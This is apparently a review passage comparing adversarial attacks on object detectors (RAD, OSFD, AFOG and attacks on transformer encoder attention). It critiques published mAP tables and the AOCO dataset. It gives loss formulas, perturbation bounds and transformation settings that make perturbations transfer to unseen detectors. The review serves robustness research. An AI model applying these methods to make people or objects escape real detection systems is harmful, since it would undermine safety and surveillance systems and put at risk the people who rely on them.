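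The effect of TOG, an attack on a detector's outputs, varied widely with the detector used to compute it. YOLOF scored 59.1 on unaltered photographs. TOG reduced that score to 33.2 when computed on YOLOv3, 11.3 when computed on Mask R-CNN and 3.2 when computed on Faster R-CNN. YOLOF and Faster R-CNN both have ResNet backbones, while YOLOv3 has a Darknet-53 backbone, so a shared backbone type may explain part of the gap. However, the Mask R-CNN in this test had a transformer backbone, and perturbations computed on it still transferred better than those computed on YOLOv3.

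These results do not prove that RAD's ranking of surrogates is wrong, because relevance maps may be unusually clear on YOLOv3, just as Chen found VGG19's maps clearer than those of other classifiers. RAD's own segmentation results are stronger evidence of a problem.

### Segmentation and the reversed ranking

Three of the nine detectors mark the exact pixels of each object as well as drawing boxes, a task called instance segmentation. They are Mask R-CNN, Cascade Mask R-CNN and Hybrid Task Cascade. Their segmentation mAP is calculated like detection mAP, except that the IoU compares the marked areas (masks) instead of the boxes.

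Chen and colleagues report that RAD lowered segmentation mAP by more than 70%, but this holds only for perturbations computed on Mask R-CNN. Those computed on RetinaNet lowered it by 68 to 70%, and those computed on YOLOv3 by 50 to 53%.

YOLOv3 was the strongest of the three surrogates for detection but the weakest for segmentation. This reversal appears within each detector. Each cell in the table gives detection mAP first and segmentation mAP second.

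| Surrogate for RAD | Mask R-CNN | Cascade Mask R-CNN | Hybrid Task Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, unaltered | 42.1 / 38.0 | 45.7 / 39.4 | 46.9 / 40.8 |
| None, shrunken with noise | 35.0 / 31.0 | 37.5 / 31.9 | 38.8 / 33.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 20.4 / 17.9 | 22.3 / 18.6 | 23.8 / 20.3 |
| RetinaNet | 29.3 / 11.6 | 31.7 / 11.9 | 33.8 / 12.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | 1.1 / 1.2 | 33.1 / 11.1 | 34.9 / 11.8 |

In the first three rows, segmentation mAP is between 83% and 90% of detection mAP. This is expected, because Mask R-CNN first finds a box and then marks the object inside it, using the same class and confidence for both. If it misses the box, it cannot mark the object. However, segmentation mAP drops to less than 41% of detection mAP when RetinaNet is the surrogate, and also when Mask R-CNN's perturbations transfer to the other two models.

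Taken literally, these rows mean that the perturbations badly damaged the masks but left the boxes fairly good. Mask R-CNN had a detection mAP of 29.3 under RetinaNet's perturbations. Its detection score at the 0.50 threshold must have been at least that high, because the COCO average includes stricter thresholds, but its masks scored only 19.2 at the same threshold. This would be a strange effect for an attack on RetinaNet, which does not produce masks.

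More likely, the detection and segmentation scores for these two surrogates come from different sets of images, perhaps from different versions of the attack. The slightly larger photographs used for Mask R-CNN, 448 pixels on the longer side instead of 416, cannot explain the gap, because RetinaNet shows the same pattern with 416-pixel photographs, the size used for YOLOv3.

If the segmentation scores are right and the usual ratio holds, RetinaNet's perturbations should have reduced Mask R-CNN's detection mAP to about 13, well below the 20.4 for YOLOv3. The main experiment would then understate RAD's strength, and the surrogates would rank much as they did for Ding and colleagues. If the detection scores are right, RAD's success depends heavily on YOLOv3. The large difference between transfer from YOLOv3 to Mask R-CNN and transfer in the other direction also depends on these doubtful detection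 scores. The results with YOLOv3 as surrogate are consistent across both tasks, so the headline figures are unaffected.

### The AOCO dataset

Chen and colleagues also released Adversarial Objects in Context (AOCO), a counterpart to DAmageNet for detectors. It contains 5,000 images for detection, perturbed using YOLOv3, and 5,000 for segmentation, perturbed using Mask R-CNN. Both sets use the same COCO validation photographs. Chen and colleagues describe AOCO as the first adversarial dataset for either task.

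The segmentation half could resolve the conflict between the two rankings, because anyone could run Cascade Mask R-CNN on those images and record its boxes and masks in the same run. A detection mAP near 33 would confirm the strange gap, while one near 13 would show that the published detection scores came from other images.

AOCO can quickly show that a detector is vulnerable, but a good score is much weaker evidence that a detector is robust. As with DAmageNet, a model may do well only because it differs from the surrogate. A developer could also raise the score by adding a filter that removes this particular pattern. An attacker who knew about the filter could compute perturbations that survive it, which AOCO cannot test.

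Comparisons with ordinary COCO scores are also misleading, because the AOCO images are smaller. A detector that is good at finding small objects will lose less on AOCO than one that isn't, even if the perturbation affects both equally. To separate the effect of image size from that of the perturbation, a tester would need unperturbed copies of the photographs at the same size. YOLOv3's score on the detection half and Mask R-CNN's on the segmentation half are white-box results, so neither belongs in a ranking of transfer. Excluding Mask R-CNN leaves only two models in the published segmentation results for comparing transfer.

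Chen and colleagues also suggest using AOCO for adversarial training. Its images come from the COCO validation set, which researchers normally use to test detectors, so a detector trained on them would have an unfair advantage in that test. Developers would do better to run RAD on COCO's training images.

No one seems to have independently checked RAD's figures. Ding and colleagues left RAD out of their comparison and used PASCAL VOC instead of AOCO. Yahn and colleagues discuss RAD in their review of earlier attacks but describe its surrogate as Faster R-CNN, which Chen and colleagues used only as a victim. They evaluated their own attack on COCO and PASCAL VOC photographs.

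## Distorting object features without a relevance map (2024)

Four years after RAD, Ding and colleagues obtained strong transfer between detectors without an explanation method. Their attack, Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion (OSFD), changes the features in the surrogate's backbone and does not use the detector's outputs. A backbone produces features in several stages, usually on increasingly coarse grids. The numbers in these grids, called responses, tend to be high on objects and close to zero elsewhere. OSFD lowers the high responses on an object and raises the low ones around it.

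Features with a high response can have low relevance. For example, a backbone may respond strongly to a bus even if the rest of the detector doesn't use those responses. LRP should give them little relevance for any reported box, but OSFD still attacks them.

Ding and colleagues chose the backbone because it is the part detectors most often share, while an attack on the outputs may exploit quirks of the surrogate's later parts.

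### Pushing responses down and up

OSFD compares the responses to the attacked image with an exaggerated version of the responses to the original:

L_OSFD(x̃) = Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ [ Fᵢⱼ(T(x̃)) − k · Fᵢⱼ(x) ]²

Here x is the original image, x̃ is the attacked image, and Fᵢⱼ is response j in stage i of the backbone. Nᵢ is the number of responses in that stage, and T is a random transformation such as a small rotation. The attacker maximises this loss, with k set to 3.

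If the middle of a dog produces a response of 4 in the original image, the reference value is 3 × 4 = 12. The attacked image also starts with a response of about 4, so the squared distance is (4 − 12)² = 64. The attack lowers the response because a response of 3 increases the squared distance to 81, while a response of 5 would reduce it to 49.

Just beside the dog, the original response and the reference are both close to 0. If the rotation moves the dog's edge onto this spot, the attacked response there might be 1, giving a squared distance of 1. Raising the response to 2 increases the squared distance to 4, so the attack raises it here.

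The upward push depends on the transformation. If the image did not move, a spot with a response of 1 would have a reference of 3, and the attack would lower that response too.

Setting k to 1 gives an older attack, NRDM, which maximises the distance between the original and attacked features. The dog's response of 4 then has a reference of 4, so the gradient is zero at the start, and the random noise added to the image determines which way the response moves. With k = 3, high responses have a clear direction from the first round.

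### Rotation, resizing and blur

In every round, OSFD rotates the attacked image by a random angle of up to 7 degrees around a point near the middle of an object or of the whole image. At 7 degrees, a point 100 pixels from the centre of rotation moves about 12 pixels. The middle of the object barely moves, so it still lines up with its own high reference values, but parts of the object's edge move over the background.

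OSFD also resizes and pads the image by an amount that depends on the size of a randomly chosen object, which keeps small objects from moving so far that they no longer overlap their original position. The largest scaling factor is 1 + 0.8 × (object height / image height), up to a limit of 1.1. In an image 800 pixels high, an object of 50 pixels allows a factor of 1.05 and up to 40 pixels of padding, and every object taller than 100 pixels reaches the limit.

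Ding and colleagues call the last transformation a Gaussian blur, but they give it a mean as well as a standard deviation and say it adds noise to the features. A blur has no mean, so this step may add random noise to the image rather than blur it.

The rotation and resizing use the true object boxes from the dataset's labels, which an attacker would not have for a new photograph. The surrogate's own detections would probably work instead. *AugTrans* (Pandey, Mi and colleagues, 2026) used similar transformations in an attack on the detector's training loss. Its perturbations, computed on Faster R-CNN, reduced the mAP of YOLOv5s on COCO from 32.6 to 2.1 with labelled boxes and to 1.9 with predicted ones.

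### Results from four surrogates

Ding and colleagues scaled their 2,000 VOC2012 photographs to 800 by 800 pixels, set the bound to 5 on the 0 to 255 scale and ran every attack for 200 rounds. They added momentum and Diverse Input, the random shrinking and padding that Chen and colleagues had tried in RAD, to the earlier attacks. Besides NRDM, they tested three other feature attacks (FDA, NAA and RPA) and TOG, which maximises the detector's training loss.

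Each cell below is the mean COCO mAP of the seven victim detectors. Ding and colleagues report mAP on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 11.8 in the bottom row is 0.118 on their scale. VFNet is a one-stage detector without preset boxes.

| Attack | On YOLOv3 | On VFNet | On Faster R-CNN | On Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 61.7 |
| TOG | 37.3 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| NRDM | 27.2 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
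| FDA | 32.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 43.7 |
| NAA | 31.6 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| RPA | 29.4 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| OSFD with Diverse Input | 15.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| OSFD | 11.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

OSFD did the most damage with every surrogate, and most of its lead over NRDM comes from the factor k. NRDM and OSFD with Diverse Input differ only in k, so comparing them isolates its effect. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, raising k from 1 to 3 lowered the victims' mean by 12.2 points, and OSFD's own transformations lowered it by another 3.2. This comparison is cleaner than the one between RAD and DAG, where it is unclear whether both attacks used darkened copies.

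The loss does need some transformation. When Ding and colleagues removed all three transformations from the attack on Faster R-CNN, the victims' mean rose from 3.9 to 19.5, worse than any other attack from that surrogate. Removing them one at a time gave 6.2 without rotation, 4.8 without resizing and 4.6 without blur. This fits the idea that the attack has to raise the responses around an object as well as lower those on it. But random transformations usually improve transfer, and NRDM was not tested without them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

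FDA also pushes responses in both directions, but it compares each response with the average of all the features at that position, lowering those above the average and raising those below it. If three features have responses of 6, 2 and 1, the average is 3, so FDA lowers the first and raises the other two. Attacks generated from VFNet and Faster R-CNN worked well, but those from YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN worked badly. Ding and colleagues suggest that the average is a poor dividing line in YOLOv3, whose features can be negative.

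They also conclude from NRDM's results that attacks on features generally transfer better than attacks on the detector's training loss. NRDM did transfer better than TOG, a training-loss attack, on YOLOv3 and VFNet, but the two tied on Mask R-CNN, and TOG did better on Faster R-CNN. Distorting features does not guarantee better transfer, so the way the attack distorts them must matter.

### Weighting features by importance

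NAA and RPA, both designed for image classifiers, are the most similar to RAD of the attacks in this test. They use the image's label to compute how strongly each feature affects the model's output, and average the gradients over several altered versions of the image. They then concentrate on the features with the highest estimated importance. For example, they would give more weight to a feature with a response of 2 and an importance of 0.9 than to one with a response of 4 and an importance of 0.1, whereas OSFD would focus on the feature with the response of 4.

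With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, both did worse than NRDM, which ignores importance. Ding and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to complex detectors. The gradients pass through the surrogate's prediction layers, so the estimated importance partly reflects how that detector turns features into boxes. If this explanation is right, RAD may have the same problem, because its relevance also starts at the class scores and passes through the prediction layers.

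Results on the other three surrogates don't support such a general conclusion. RPA did better than NRDM on all three and NAA did better on two, so importance estimates helped more often than they hurt. YOLOv3 was the exception, although it was RAD's best surrogate for detection.

The comparison with OSFD is more informative because, even with the same Diverse Input transformation, OSFD did more damage than NAA and RPA from all four surrogates. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, it left the victims with about half the mAP that NAA and RPA did. Strong transfer between detectors therefore doesn't require an estimate of which features matter to the output. Such an estimate might still improve OSFD, for example by giving more weight to responses that are both high and relevant, but Ding and colleagues did not try this.

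The OSFD result also shows that strong activations can be a good target for an attack even if they don't explain a detection well. OSFD relies on strong activations, but in Florez-Zela's deletion test, maps based only on the strongest pattern of activations were much less faithful than D-RISE's.

Pandey and colleagues do not use a relevance map in their loss, but they computed Grad-CAM maps for several detectors before and after the attack. In one example with a chair, the maps changed from compact to scattered, and their average entropy, a measure of how spread out the values are, rose from 2.34 to 5.32. The scattered maps that Chen and colleagues show after RAD are therefore what one would expect from any successful attack.

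### How much a shared backbone explains

Four of the eight detectors in Ding and colleagues' test have a ResNet-50 backbone, and Faster R-CNN has the deeper ResNet-101. The figures below show how much the backbone matters. They are mean mAPs for attacks on VFNet, one of the four with ResNet-50, with the victims grouped by backbone.

| Victims | Backbone | No attack | TOG | NRDM | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
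| YOLOF, FCOS, DETR | ResNet-50 | 59.9 | 9.4 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 62.2 | 16.8 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN, YOLOX | other types | 63.1 | 35.3 | 24.2 | 9.1 |

All three attacks did far more damage to detectors with a ResNet backbone. Most strikingly, OSFD reduced DETR's mAP from 62.3 to 0.1, even though VFNet has no counterpart to DETR's encoder, decoder and fixed slots. Ding and colleagues conclude that similar backbones have similar weaknesses even when the rest of the detector is different. Three of the seven victims use the same type of backbone as VFNet, so the average over all victims makes attacks from VFNet look more general than they are.

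A small test in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) did the reverse and changed only the backbone. On 500 COCO images, projected gradient descent reduced the mAP of a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone from 33.5 to almost zero. The same perturbations reduced the mAP of a version with a MobileNet backbone only from 53.7 to 45.0, a loss of 16%, although the perturbation bound was 16. The version with the smaller MobileNet backbone would normally have the lower clean score, so the two clean scores may come from different versions of mAP, but the relative losses still differ greatly.

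Other groups have found a similar pattern. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) compares three surrogates and reports that perturbations from ResNet-based detectors worked on most of the nine models tested. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023) gets its best transfer by combining attacks on versions of one detector, each with a different common backbone, and suggests that this might be enough to attack any detector.

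However, perturbations can also transfer without a shared backbone. None of the other seven detectors in Ding and colleagues' test uses YOLOv3's Darknet-53, although YOLOX has a related network. OSFD computed on YOLOv3 still cut their mean mAP from 63.6 to 11.8, a loss of 81%. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports success rates of 74% to 84% for perturbations computed on YOLOv8x and tested on Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and a Swin Transformer model. DAG reached only 16% on the same task. Success rates can't be converted into lost mAP, but identical backbones can't easily explain these results.

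Shared training may partly explain this too, as it may for RAD's transfer. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) note in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that backbones are usually pretrained on ImageNet. All eight detectors that Ding and colleagues tested were then trained on COCO. Li and colleagues also found that the backbone matters more for a detector's resistance to attack than the parts that produce the boxes.

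If shared training causes perturbations to transfer, RAD and OSFD may exploit the same weakness, RAD through the class scores and OSFD directly through the backbone. The similar relevance maps that Chen and colleagues observed could then be another result of that training rather than the reason for the transfer.

### An independent test

Winter and colleagues tested OSFD on the VOC2007 test photographs with detectors trained on COCO, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of its mAP that each detector lost. DINO is a newer transformer detector, and Swin is a family of transformer backbones.

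| Detector tested | Backbone | OSFD on YOLOv3 | OSFD on Faster R-CNN | OSFD on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 91 (surrogate) | 70 | 67 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 93 | 97 | 89 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 91 | 96 (surrogate) | 90 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 90 | 93 | 90 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86 | 78 | 99 (surrogate) |
| YOLOX | CSPDarknet | 84 | 70 | 76 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 27 | 15 | 40 |

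These results confirm that OSFD transfers well and that the backbone affects how well it transfers. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN did the most damage to the two other detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone. DINO was damaged most when the surrogate was Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is from the same family as DINO's.

Ding and colleagues found YOLOv3 the weakest surrogate for OSFD, but in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, its perturbations did more damage on average than Faster R-CNN's. On the four detectors that never served as surrogates, perturbations from YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN caused similar mean losses of 73% and 74%. The ranking of surrogates evidently depends on the test, so RAD's unusual success with YOLOv3 is less suspicious than the earlier comparison suggested.

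Transfer fails most clearly on DINO. Jayasundara et al. and Yahn et al. both write that attacks built on convolutional detectors transfer poorly to detection transformers. This is true of DINO but not of DETR, which lost at least 89% whichever surrogate was used. The backbones may explain the difference, since this DINO used a large Swin network and DETR used a ResNet-50. Pandey et al. attacked a DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone, using perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN with the same type of backbone, and reduced its mAP on COCO to 5.4. This evidence is indirect because the attacks and datasets differ, but it suggests that DINO's resistance depends heavily on its backbone. Running OSFD on two versions of DINO that differ only in the backbone would test this directly.

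Winter and colleagues also separated errors in finding objects from errors in naming them. When they attacked Faster R-CNN with perturbations from YOLOv3, its average precision with all classes merged into one fell by 95%. The share of real objects that it both located and named correctly fell by only 66%, from 90% to about 31%, so many false boxes must have accompanied the correct ones. Ding and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they describe the original objects as always escaping detection on the attacked detectors, though some of the correct boxes may have had such low confidence that a system in use would discard them.

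Winter and colleagues measured a maximum change of 7 per pixel value, so the perturbations also exceeded their intended bound of 5. They estimated how visible the changes were with LPIPS, which compares two images' features in a neural network. OSFD computed on YOLOv3 scored 0.19, while a rival attack with a bound of 10 scored only 0.11. By their rough estimate, people hardly notice changes below 0.2. Each image took 44 seconds on one graphics card, so OSFD is better suited to altering stored photographs than live video.

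### Comparing OSFD with RAD

Nobody seems to have tested OSFD and RAD under the same conditions. Ding and colleagues chose TOG as the strongest existing attack on detectors. Winter and colleagues describe RAD in their review but left it out of their benchmark. Pandey and colleagues list DAG and TOG among their baselines, but not RAD or OSFD.

Separate tests suggest that OSFD is stronger than RAD. Computed on YOLOv3, OSFD cut Faster R-CNN's mAP by 79% in the original test and 91% in the independent one, while RAD cut it by 58% with a bound of 16. But OSFD ran for 200 rounds and RAD for ten, and the tests used different photograph collections and Faster R-CNN models. Part of RAD's 58% reduction also comes from shrinking the photographs.

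A fair comparison of RAD and OSFD would use the same photographs, surrogate, bound and number of rounds. It would also give RAD the rotation and resizing that OSFD uses, because removing all the transformations made OSFD's result five times worse. A remaining gap would show whether backbone features are a better target than a relevance map only if the comparison met these conditions.

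## Attacks on the attention of detection transformers (2025 and 2026)

Chen and colleagues tested RAD only on convolutional detectors, so its scores on detection transformers come from other researchers. Yahn and colleagues list a mAP under RAD of 27.2 for DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone (DETR-R50) and 47.2 for a detector with a Swin backbone. On unaltered COCO images, they measured 42.1 for DETR-R50 and 56.8 for DINO with Swin-L, the large version of Swin. By these figures, RAD reduced DETR's mAP by 35% and the Swin detector's by 17%. The eight convolutional detectors that Chen and colleagues attacked lost between 35% and 58%.

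### Where RAD's scores on transformers come from

Yahn and colleagues took both RAD scores from a 2024 paper by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, which introduced another transfer attack, GHFD. They did not run RAD themselves. Jayasundara and colleagues then took the scores from Yahn and colleagues, so the agreement between the papers does not confirm the measurement.

The surrogate is also uncertain. Yahn and colleagues list it as Faster R-CNN, which Chen and colleagues never used as a surrogate. Perhaps Wang and colleagues ran all the attacks on Faster R-CNN to compare them. If so, 27.2 may understate what RAD can do, since YOLOv3 was by far its best surrogate for detection in the original tests.

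It is also unclear how much of the Swin detector's drop in mAP comes from the perturbation. Yahn and colleagues label the column only "Swin", so Wang and colleagues may have used a model with a clean score other than 56.8. They may also have shrunk the photographs, as Chen and colleagues did. In the original control, the convolutional victim models lost an average of 17% of their mAP to shrinking and random noise, as much as the Swin detector lost under RAD.

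The safest comparison is between the attacks that Wang and colleagues measured together, all with a bound of 16. RAP attacks the region proposals of two-stage detectors.

| Attack | Rounds | DETR-R50 | Swin detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | 50 | 28.6 | 50.7 |
| UEA | 50 | 28.5 | 50.7 |
| RAP | 50 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
| RAD | 10 | 27.2 | 47.2 |
| GHFD | 50 | 12.7 | 42.3 |

RAD's lead over DAG is only 1.4 points on DETR and 3.5 on the Swin detector, compared with 5.6 to 7.2 points on the convolutional detectors in Chen and colleagues' test. RAD had a fifth of the rounds, so it might have done better with more. GHFD's result shows that DETR is not generally safe from transfer attacks, and Ding and colleagues' OSFD did even more damage to it.

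Jayasundara and colleagues claim that attacks transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to the DETR family, but they cite Nazeri and colleagues, who tested only transfer from DETR to convolutional detectors. Even in that direction, the transfer rate varied with the dataset. For projected gradient descent on DETR-R50, it was 55% on COCO and 78% on KITTI, a collection of driving scenes on which Nazeri and colleagues had retrained both detectors.

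### AFOG's weighting map

AFOG, the attack by Yahn and colleagues, requires the victim's weights. It is a version of projected gradient descent that learns two things at once, a perturbation P and a weighting map A. The attacked image is

x_adv = clip( x + A ⊙ P )

where ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. P starts as random noise within the bound, and A starts at 1 everywhere. With a bound of 8, a pixel with P = 6 and A = 0.5 changes by 3. If P is 7 and A is 1.5, the product is 10.5 and clipping reduces it to 8. The map can therefore hold a change back or bring it to the bound sooner, but it cannot take a pixel past the bound.

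The attack first runs the detector on the original image and treats its detections as correct, so it needs no human labels. In each of ten rounds, it computes how far the boxes and classes have moved away from those detections. The gradient of this loss then updates both P and A:

- P ← P + α_P · sign(∂L/∂P)
- A ← A + α_A · normalised ∂L/∂A

The pseudocode subtracts these terms instead of adding them, but adding them is what fits a loss that rises as the predictions get worse.

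By the chain rule, the gradient for A at a pixel equals P times the gradient for the pixel value. Suppose that making a pixel brighter would harm the detection. A grows if P is already positive there, but if the random start made P negative, A shrinks until P changes sign. A high value in the map therefore marks a pixel where the current perturbation harms the detection, whereas relevance estimates how much the pixel contributed to the original detection.

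In Yahn and colleagues' examples, the map first concentrates on the main objects and later spreads to their surroundings, including the sky above a boat. Maps for the same photograph also differ between detectors. This does not contradict RAD's premise that relevance maps are similar, because the two kinds of map measure different things.

AFOG is less selective than the name "attention-focused" suggests. On DETR-R50, it changed 97% of the pixel values, by an average of about 4.4 on the 0 to 255 scale.

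### Results on twelve transformers

Yahn and colleagues tested AFOG on COCO with a bound of 8. They also tried two variants that change only the loss. The vanishing variant pushes the detector toward an empty list of objects. The fabrication variant pushes the confidence of all the detector's candidates toward 1, including those with low confidence.

| Detector | Unaltered | AFOG | Vanishing | Fabrication |
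|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
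| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

All twelve detectors have a transformer encoder and decoder, but some have convolutional backbones, such as ResNet, ConvNeXt and InternImage. AFOG reduced all seven versions of DINO to 12.2 or less, although they differ widely in size and backbone. This shows that the attack doesn't depend on one type of backbone when the attacker has the detector's weights.

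DETA and AlignDETR look much more robust than the other detectors under AFOG, but not when the attack uses a different loss. DETA kept 25.6 of its 62.9 points under AFOG but only 3.7 under the vanishing variant. A developer who tested DETA only with AFOG would wrongly conclude that it withstands attacks fairly well, since the vanishing variant uses the same bound and number of rounds. The paper's headline figure, a reduction by a factor of up to 37.8, also depends on the loss. It comes from the fabrication variant on AlignDETR, while the largest factor for AFOG itself is about 14.

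The weighting map contributes little to these results, and most of the damage comes from ordinary gradient descent on the boxes and classes. When Yahn and colleagues removed the map, the attack became weaker by an average of 15.1%, and by 30.6% on InternImage. If these percentages are relative to the mAP without the map, InternImage would have scored about 10.5 without it and 7.3 with it, so the map would account for about 3 of the almost 50 points the detector lost.

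AFOG also works on detectors without encoder attention. On PASCAL VOC photographs, it reduced YOLOv3's score from 83.4 to 2.3 and Faster R-CNN's from 67.4 to 2.4. The older attack TOG did slightly better on YOLOv3 with the same bound, reducing its score to 0.6.

### Where AFOG fails

When AFOG fails, the object it misses is most often the main subject of the photograph, such as a person. Yahn and colleagues show two failures on DETR-R50. In one, the weighting map concentrated on a distant person at the left edge, and the detector reported many false objects there but still found the main subject. In the other, both the map and the attack missed a fire hydrant. The map may have caused these failures by drawing the perturbation away from the subject, but the examples do not include the same attacks without the map.

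Some failures affect only the box or only the label. In the supplement, Yahn and colleagues show a couch that DINO with ViTDet still labeled correctly after the attack, but with a displaced box. With EVA as the backbone, the box stayed in place and the label changed to "bed". Both count as errors in mAP, but a robot that has to avoid furniture would cope much better with the wrong label than with the wrong position.

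The supplement also compares four detectors that had nearly identical detections on clean photographs. After AFOG, they made different mistakes, although those of DETR with ResNet-50 and DETR with ResNet-101 were more alike. Both mistakenly detected a large couch in one photograph and several small cats in another. AFOG computed a separate perturbation for each detector, so these differences don't show how the detectors would respond to the same attacked image.

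### Attackers with and without the weights

The table by Yahn and colleagues lists AFOG's score of 4.1 on DETR in the same column as RAD's 27.2, but AFOG's score comes from a white-box attack and RAD's from a black-box attack that uses a surrogate model. RAD did less damage even with twice the perturbation bound, as expected of an attack without access to the target model's gradients.

The gap therefore does not show that a weighting map works better than a relevance map. RAD also reduced YOLOv3's score from 33.4 to 0.7 when it had access to the weights. A fair comparison would give both methods the same access, bound and number of rounds.

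### Encoder attention as the target

In a preprint of August 2026, Jayasundara and colleagues attack the encoder attention itself. Each cell of DETR's feature grid first computes three lists of numbers from its features, called a query, a key and a value. An encoder layer then updates a cell as follows:

1. Compare the cell's query with every cell's key. Each comparison produces one raw score, called a logit.
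2. Turn the logits into weights that add up to 1, using softmax.
3. Add up all the cells' values, each multiplied by its weight.
4. Add the result to the features that the cell already had.

With q for the query of cell t, k for the key of cell s and d for the length of these lists, the logit is

z(t,s) = q(t) · k(s) / √d

The layer has several heads that do this in parallel. Each head has its own queries, keys and values, so different heads can give the same cell different weights.

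An earlier attack, Attention-Fool (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022), exploits the comparison in step 1. It adds a visible patch whose key attracts the queries of all the other cells. These cells then attend mostly to the patch, and DETR misses the remaining objects. The paper, *Give Me Your Attention*, reports that patches covering 0.5% of the image can reduce DETR's mAP on COCO below 3. The result depends on the model, though, and Yahn and colleagues list only 21.0 for DETR-R50.

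Jayasundara and colleagues spread a faint perturbation over the whole image instead of using a patch, with the same bound of 8 and ten rounds as AFOG. Before the attack starts, they run the detector once and select the cells inside its detected boxes. For every selected cell and every head, they record the logits in the final encoder layer and calculate a corrupted version. Projected gradient descent then changes the image to bring the real logits closer to the corrupted ones. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two and contains no term for boxes or classes.

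If a car covers 4 by 3 cells of a 20 by 15 grid, the attack selects 12 cells. Each cell has a row of 300 logits, so the attack tries to change 3,600 logits in every head.

### Four ways to corrupt a row

Jayasundara and colleagues tried four corrupted versions, or targets. Take a grid with only four cells, and suppose that a cell on a dog has logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The four targets are:

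| Target | What it does | Logits | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | makes all weights equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Re-ranking | reverses the order | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 |
| Permutation (one example) | shuffles the logits | 0, 2, −1, 1 | 0.09, 0.64, 0.03, 0.24 |
| Peak-suppression | gives the lowest-weighted cell the peak and flattens the rest | −1, −1, −1, 2 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.87 |

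Dispersion would give every cell on the dog the same average of the whole image, including the grass and the sky. Re-ranking would make each cell draw mostly on cells it had previously given little or no weight. Permutation would keep the four weights but assign them to the wrong cells. Peak-suppression would put almost all the weight on the cell that had mattered least.

### Why the attack works before the softmax

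The attack could compare the weights instead of the logits, but gradients become very small when they pass through softmax. The slope of a cell's weight a with respect to its own logit is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.02 for a weight of 0.98. In a grid of 300 cells, the average weight is 1/300, which has a slope of about 0.003.

Unequal slopes cause a problem that uniformly small ones would not, because projected gradient descent uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Cells with weights close to 0 or 1 have almost no influence on the direction in which a pixel moves, even if their weights are furthest from the target. Using the logits instead of the weights lets these cells influence that direction.

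Jayasundara and colleagues confirmed on DETR-R50 that the attacks work better on the logits than on the weights. Dispersion reduced mAP to 0.97 when applied to the logits and to 7.96 when applied to the weights. Re-ranking reduced it to 1.28 and 7.45, respectively.

Logits also describe attention less exactly than weights do, because adding the same number to every logit in a row leaves the weights unchanged. In the example above, the mean squared distance from the original logits to the re-ranking target is 6. If every logit rises by 1, the distance falls to 5, although the cell still draws on the same cells in the same proportions. The attack can therefore reduce its loss by changing the queries and keys without changing the attention.

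This makes the results on the attention weights harder to interpret. The version that most directly targets attention did less damage than AFOG, which left DETR-R50 at 4.1. Small gradients may explain all of the difference, or some of AFOG's damage may come from changes outside the attention weights.

### Deformable attention

DINO uses a different mechanism, called deformable attention. Each cell predicts a few positions to read from and a weight for each, rather than comparing itself with every other cell. On a 20 by 15 grid with four positions per cell, a head needs 1,200 weights instead of the 90,000 needed for full attention. Having fewer weights makes the mechanism practical for larger grids.

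Attention-Fool has no obvious way to take control of this mechanism, because no single key is compared with every cell. Jayasundara and colleagues describe a later attack by Alam and colleagues that gets around this with two patches, one of which redirects the reading positions of nearby cells toward the other.

The attack by Jayasundara and colleagues needs little adjustment for deformable attention, whose weights also add up to 1. It applies the same four targets to the few weights of each cell. Its loss does not include the predicted reading positions, although the perturbation may well change them.

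### Results of the encoder attack

Jayasundara and colleagues measured the following mAP on COCO. The random perturbation had the same bound as the attacks.

| Detector | Unaltered | Random | Dispersion | Re-ranking | Peak-suppression | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 2.48 | 2.58 |
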